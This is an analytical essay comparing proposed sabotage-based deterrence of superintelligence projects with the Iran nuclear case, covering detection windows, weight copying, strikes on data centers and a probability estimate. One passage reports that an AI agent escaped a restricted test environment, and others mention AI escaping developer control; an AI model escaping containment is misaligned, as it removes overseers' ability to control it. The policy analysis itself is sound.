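If a government had missed Iran enriching uranium to weapons grade, it would still have had some chance to discover the months of weapons work that had to follow. Estimates of the equivalent interval for AI vary enormously. Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before anyone outside had identified it, and that a red line at autonomous research is the latest possible one. Permitted use may be very close to dangerous use, because AI systems that write software on their own could soon be improving AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage.

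MAIM can work only if the speed of AI progress falls within a certain range. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. Delaney observes that if progress is too fast, China might not notice an American breakthrough in time, and if it is too slow, the United States might never gain a dominant lead. A takeoff over months to years would both frighten China and give it time to act.

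Recent data suggest that warning times measured by perplexity would be getting shorter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, would have taken eleven months at the old pace but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. The recent trend rests on a short period, and a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability. Still, a government that needed three months to detect a change, consult its allies and prepare an attack could have acted within the window at the old pace but not at the new one.

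With a pretrained AI model, as with Iran's 60% enriched uranium, much of the work is already done. Analysts can calculate how little more enrichment the uranium needs to reach weapons grade, but not how much more training a model needs to reach a given capability, because nobody knows in advance what further training will produce.

AI may have a later stage comparable to weaponization, in which a state with superintelligence must turn it into military power. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could quickly disable a rival's nuclear forces. Command systems can be cut off from outside networks, and an attacker that destroyed most of the rival's missiles might still face dozens of warheads. This stage would give rivals more time, although Hendrycks and Khoja think superhuman engineers could shorten it considerably. The delay would offer no protection against an AI that escapes its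 developer's control.

Poor visibility and sudden progress could also lead a government to attack by mistake. Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments would struggle to observe their rivals' progress and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report both arguments, accept the danger but say it comes from the race itself, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce it. Any reduction depends on inspection arrangements that governments have yet to accept.

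### Copies, and what sabotage can destroy

Iran's uranium can be in only one place at a time. Israel and the United States could bury it, count it or demand that Iran ship it abroad. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy without removing the original. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy but would struggle to prove there were no others.

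Copying also limits what sabotage can achieve. Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that developers track a model's performance closely during training and could restore the last good version if someone corrupted it. A worm that damaged chips might not get far before operators cut the power. He adds that Stuxnet probably reached only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the strategy games he has taken part in, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He calls this a limited sample, and a game's results also depend on its designers' assumptions.

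Iran could turn its 60% uranium into bomb material with a single cascade, but a state with a stolen or rescued model would need a great many chips to run thousands of copies as AI researchers at once. Destroying enough data centers could therefore hurt an AI project more than destroying centrifuges hurt Iran.

A rival could also respond by stealing the model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which might keep it close enough to the United States that it wouldn't need to risk a war. In a reply posted under their article, a defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* counts theft as arguably a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Delaney adds that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same model. Theft also does nothing to prevent loss of control, and it increases the number of states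 with a dangerous model.

If sabotage can only delay a project, it may not frighten a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as writing that halting AI development would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack." Either way, the state loses its program. The condition for stopping that applied to Iran shows how much this matters. If complying brings no attack, a government does better to stop when

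q × L > (1 − q) × G

Here q is the chance that an attack succeeds, G is the gain from finishing the project, and L is the harm an attack does to the government beyond the loss of the project, which it would also lose by stopping. Suppose G is 100. If L is only 5, the threat works only if an attack is more than 95% likely to succeed. If L is 100, because the attack would also hit power stations or start a wider conflict, 50% is enough. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, which he considers far more dangerous than the threat of sabotage alone.

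The objection is strongest when the threatener demands a complete halt. The American demand that Iran give up all enrichment had the same defect, because Iran would have lost the program by complying. A narrower limit leaves the target with something to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja propose tying the threat to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, so that a state could go on developing AI in other ways. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would force that state to spend money on defenses and reveal its intentions. That would have some value, but it would slow the state down without deterring it.

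### Civilian uses and private owners

The 2015 deal could allow Iran reactor fuel and forbid bomb material because the two are enriched to different levels. AI capabilities can't be separated as cleanly. Abecassis points out that a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A government that wanted the commercial benefits would find it hard to avoid the dangerous capability, and its rivals would find it hard to tell which it wanted.

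AI's civilian value also makes it harder for a state to comply and riskier for a rival to attack. Iran's enrichment plants contributed little to its economy, but businesses and armed forces depend on the data centers that serve AI models. Delaney expects that an attack on these data centers could seem more hostile than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change when the stakes become clear, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

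The norm against attacking data centers has already weakened, for a different reason. During the 2026 war, Iran struck an Amazon data center with drones. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, discussed the attack on a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, just over three months into the war. He said the drones were cheap and apparently had no AI, but must have had precise coordinates, perhaps with Russian or Chinese help. He saw the attack as part of an economic war that Iran chose because it could not win a conventional one.

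Shanahan said one could easily argue that a commercial data center served both military and civilian purposes. He expects states to become less reluctant to attack commercial facilities as the distinction between military and civilian use blurs. The American military was using Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, within Maven Smart System, the software that helped it choose targets in Iran. A government at war with the United States could therefore describe a commercial data center as a military target.

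The attack shows that a state will strike a commercial data center in wartime and can do so without advanced weapons. It is much weaker evidence for MAIM. Iran was retaliating for an attack, and Shanahan did not suggest that it was trying to limit anyone's AI research. Iran also hit a target within easy range, while a state trying to stop an American or Chinese project would probably have to strike the territory of a nuclear power. Finally, damage to one data center does not show that an attacker could set back a company with many others.

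Private ownership also complicates compliance. Iran's leaders could order the country's plants to stop, but in the United States private companies make many of the important decisions about AI. A foreign government might therefore threaten Washington over work that Washington neither ordered nor fully understood. Abecassis adds that a government might let its companies race ahead because it fears it would lose the lead by stepping in. Delaney expects that Washington would take more control if China began attacking, which would make Washington easier to negotiate with but might also turn a commercial race into a national one.

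In one respect, private developers may be easier to restrain than Iran was, because some already say they want limits. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI that improves itself. Delaney suggests that the United States could also slow down and cite its own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than yielding to China. Iran's leaders could not give a similar explanation because they had always described enrichment as a peaceful right.

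### The target's power to retaliate

Israel attacked Iran when Iran had little ability left to retaliate. The most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think these weapons may be the biggest obstacle to a credible threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now.

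Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. A state that sabotages an AI project is not retaliating, they say, and does not need its victim to know who did it. This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks an assured second strike, but not the worry that the victim would strike back. Secrecy might reduce that risk, but it would also weaken the threat, as it did with covert sabotage in Iran.

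MAIM requires that a state find it worthwhile to attack a rival racing to superintelligence, but not one that complies. As in the Iranian case, a strike is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by the value of the delay exceeds the attacker's losses. Suppose a strike on a nuclear power has an even chance of success and would bring the attacker losses of 60. If the attacker values the delay at 200 when its rival is racing and at 30 when it is not, the expected gains are 100 and 15, so it would attack only the racing rival.

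With these numbers, the high cost of attacking makes the promise of restraint more believable. Iran had lost the protection of that high cost by 2025, but a nuclear power that complied would have less to fear. But the threat is believable only if the attacker takes superintelligence seriously enough. If it valued delaying a racing rival at 100 instead of 200, its expected gain from attacking would be 50, and it would not attack.

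MAIM would also be mutual. Iran had to accept limits that Israel, with its own undeclared arsenal, did not. The United States and China could each accept the same limits and inspections, and Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow its own development. Mutual limits would be easier to accept than the one-sided demands made of Iran, but they would not satisfy states that are far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

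### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely it is that MAIM would happen. He breaks the argument into three claims and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | Its leaders may find such forecasts too speculative |
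| China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | It may fear escalation |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | It may move its projects underground or think China is bluffing |

All three hold with a probability of

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252

or about 25%. The result is sensitive to modest changes. If each estimate were 80%, the product would be 51%, and if each were 50%, it would be 12.5%.

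Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, the first two claims are enough for that, and their probabilities multiply to 42%. The third claim adds that the United States gives up the race. The calculation also omits the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack, so China has no reason to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate its probability. His figure is therefore better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States gives up the race than as the chance that deterrence works.

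Iran's record bears on the difference between 42% and 25%. Israel feared an Iranian bomb enough to attack, and the attack delayed the program by at least six months, but Iran has still not agreed to give up enrichment. Delaney thinks even an American retreat might not last, because each side would be tempted to resume in secret unless it could verify that the other had stopped.
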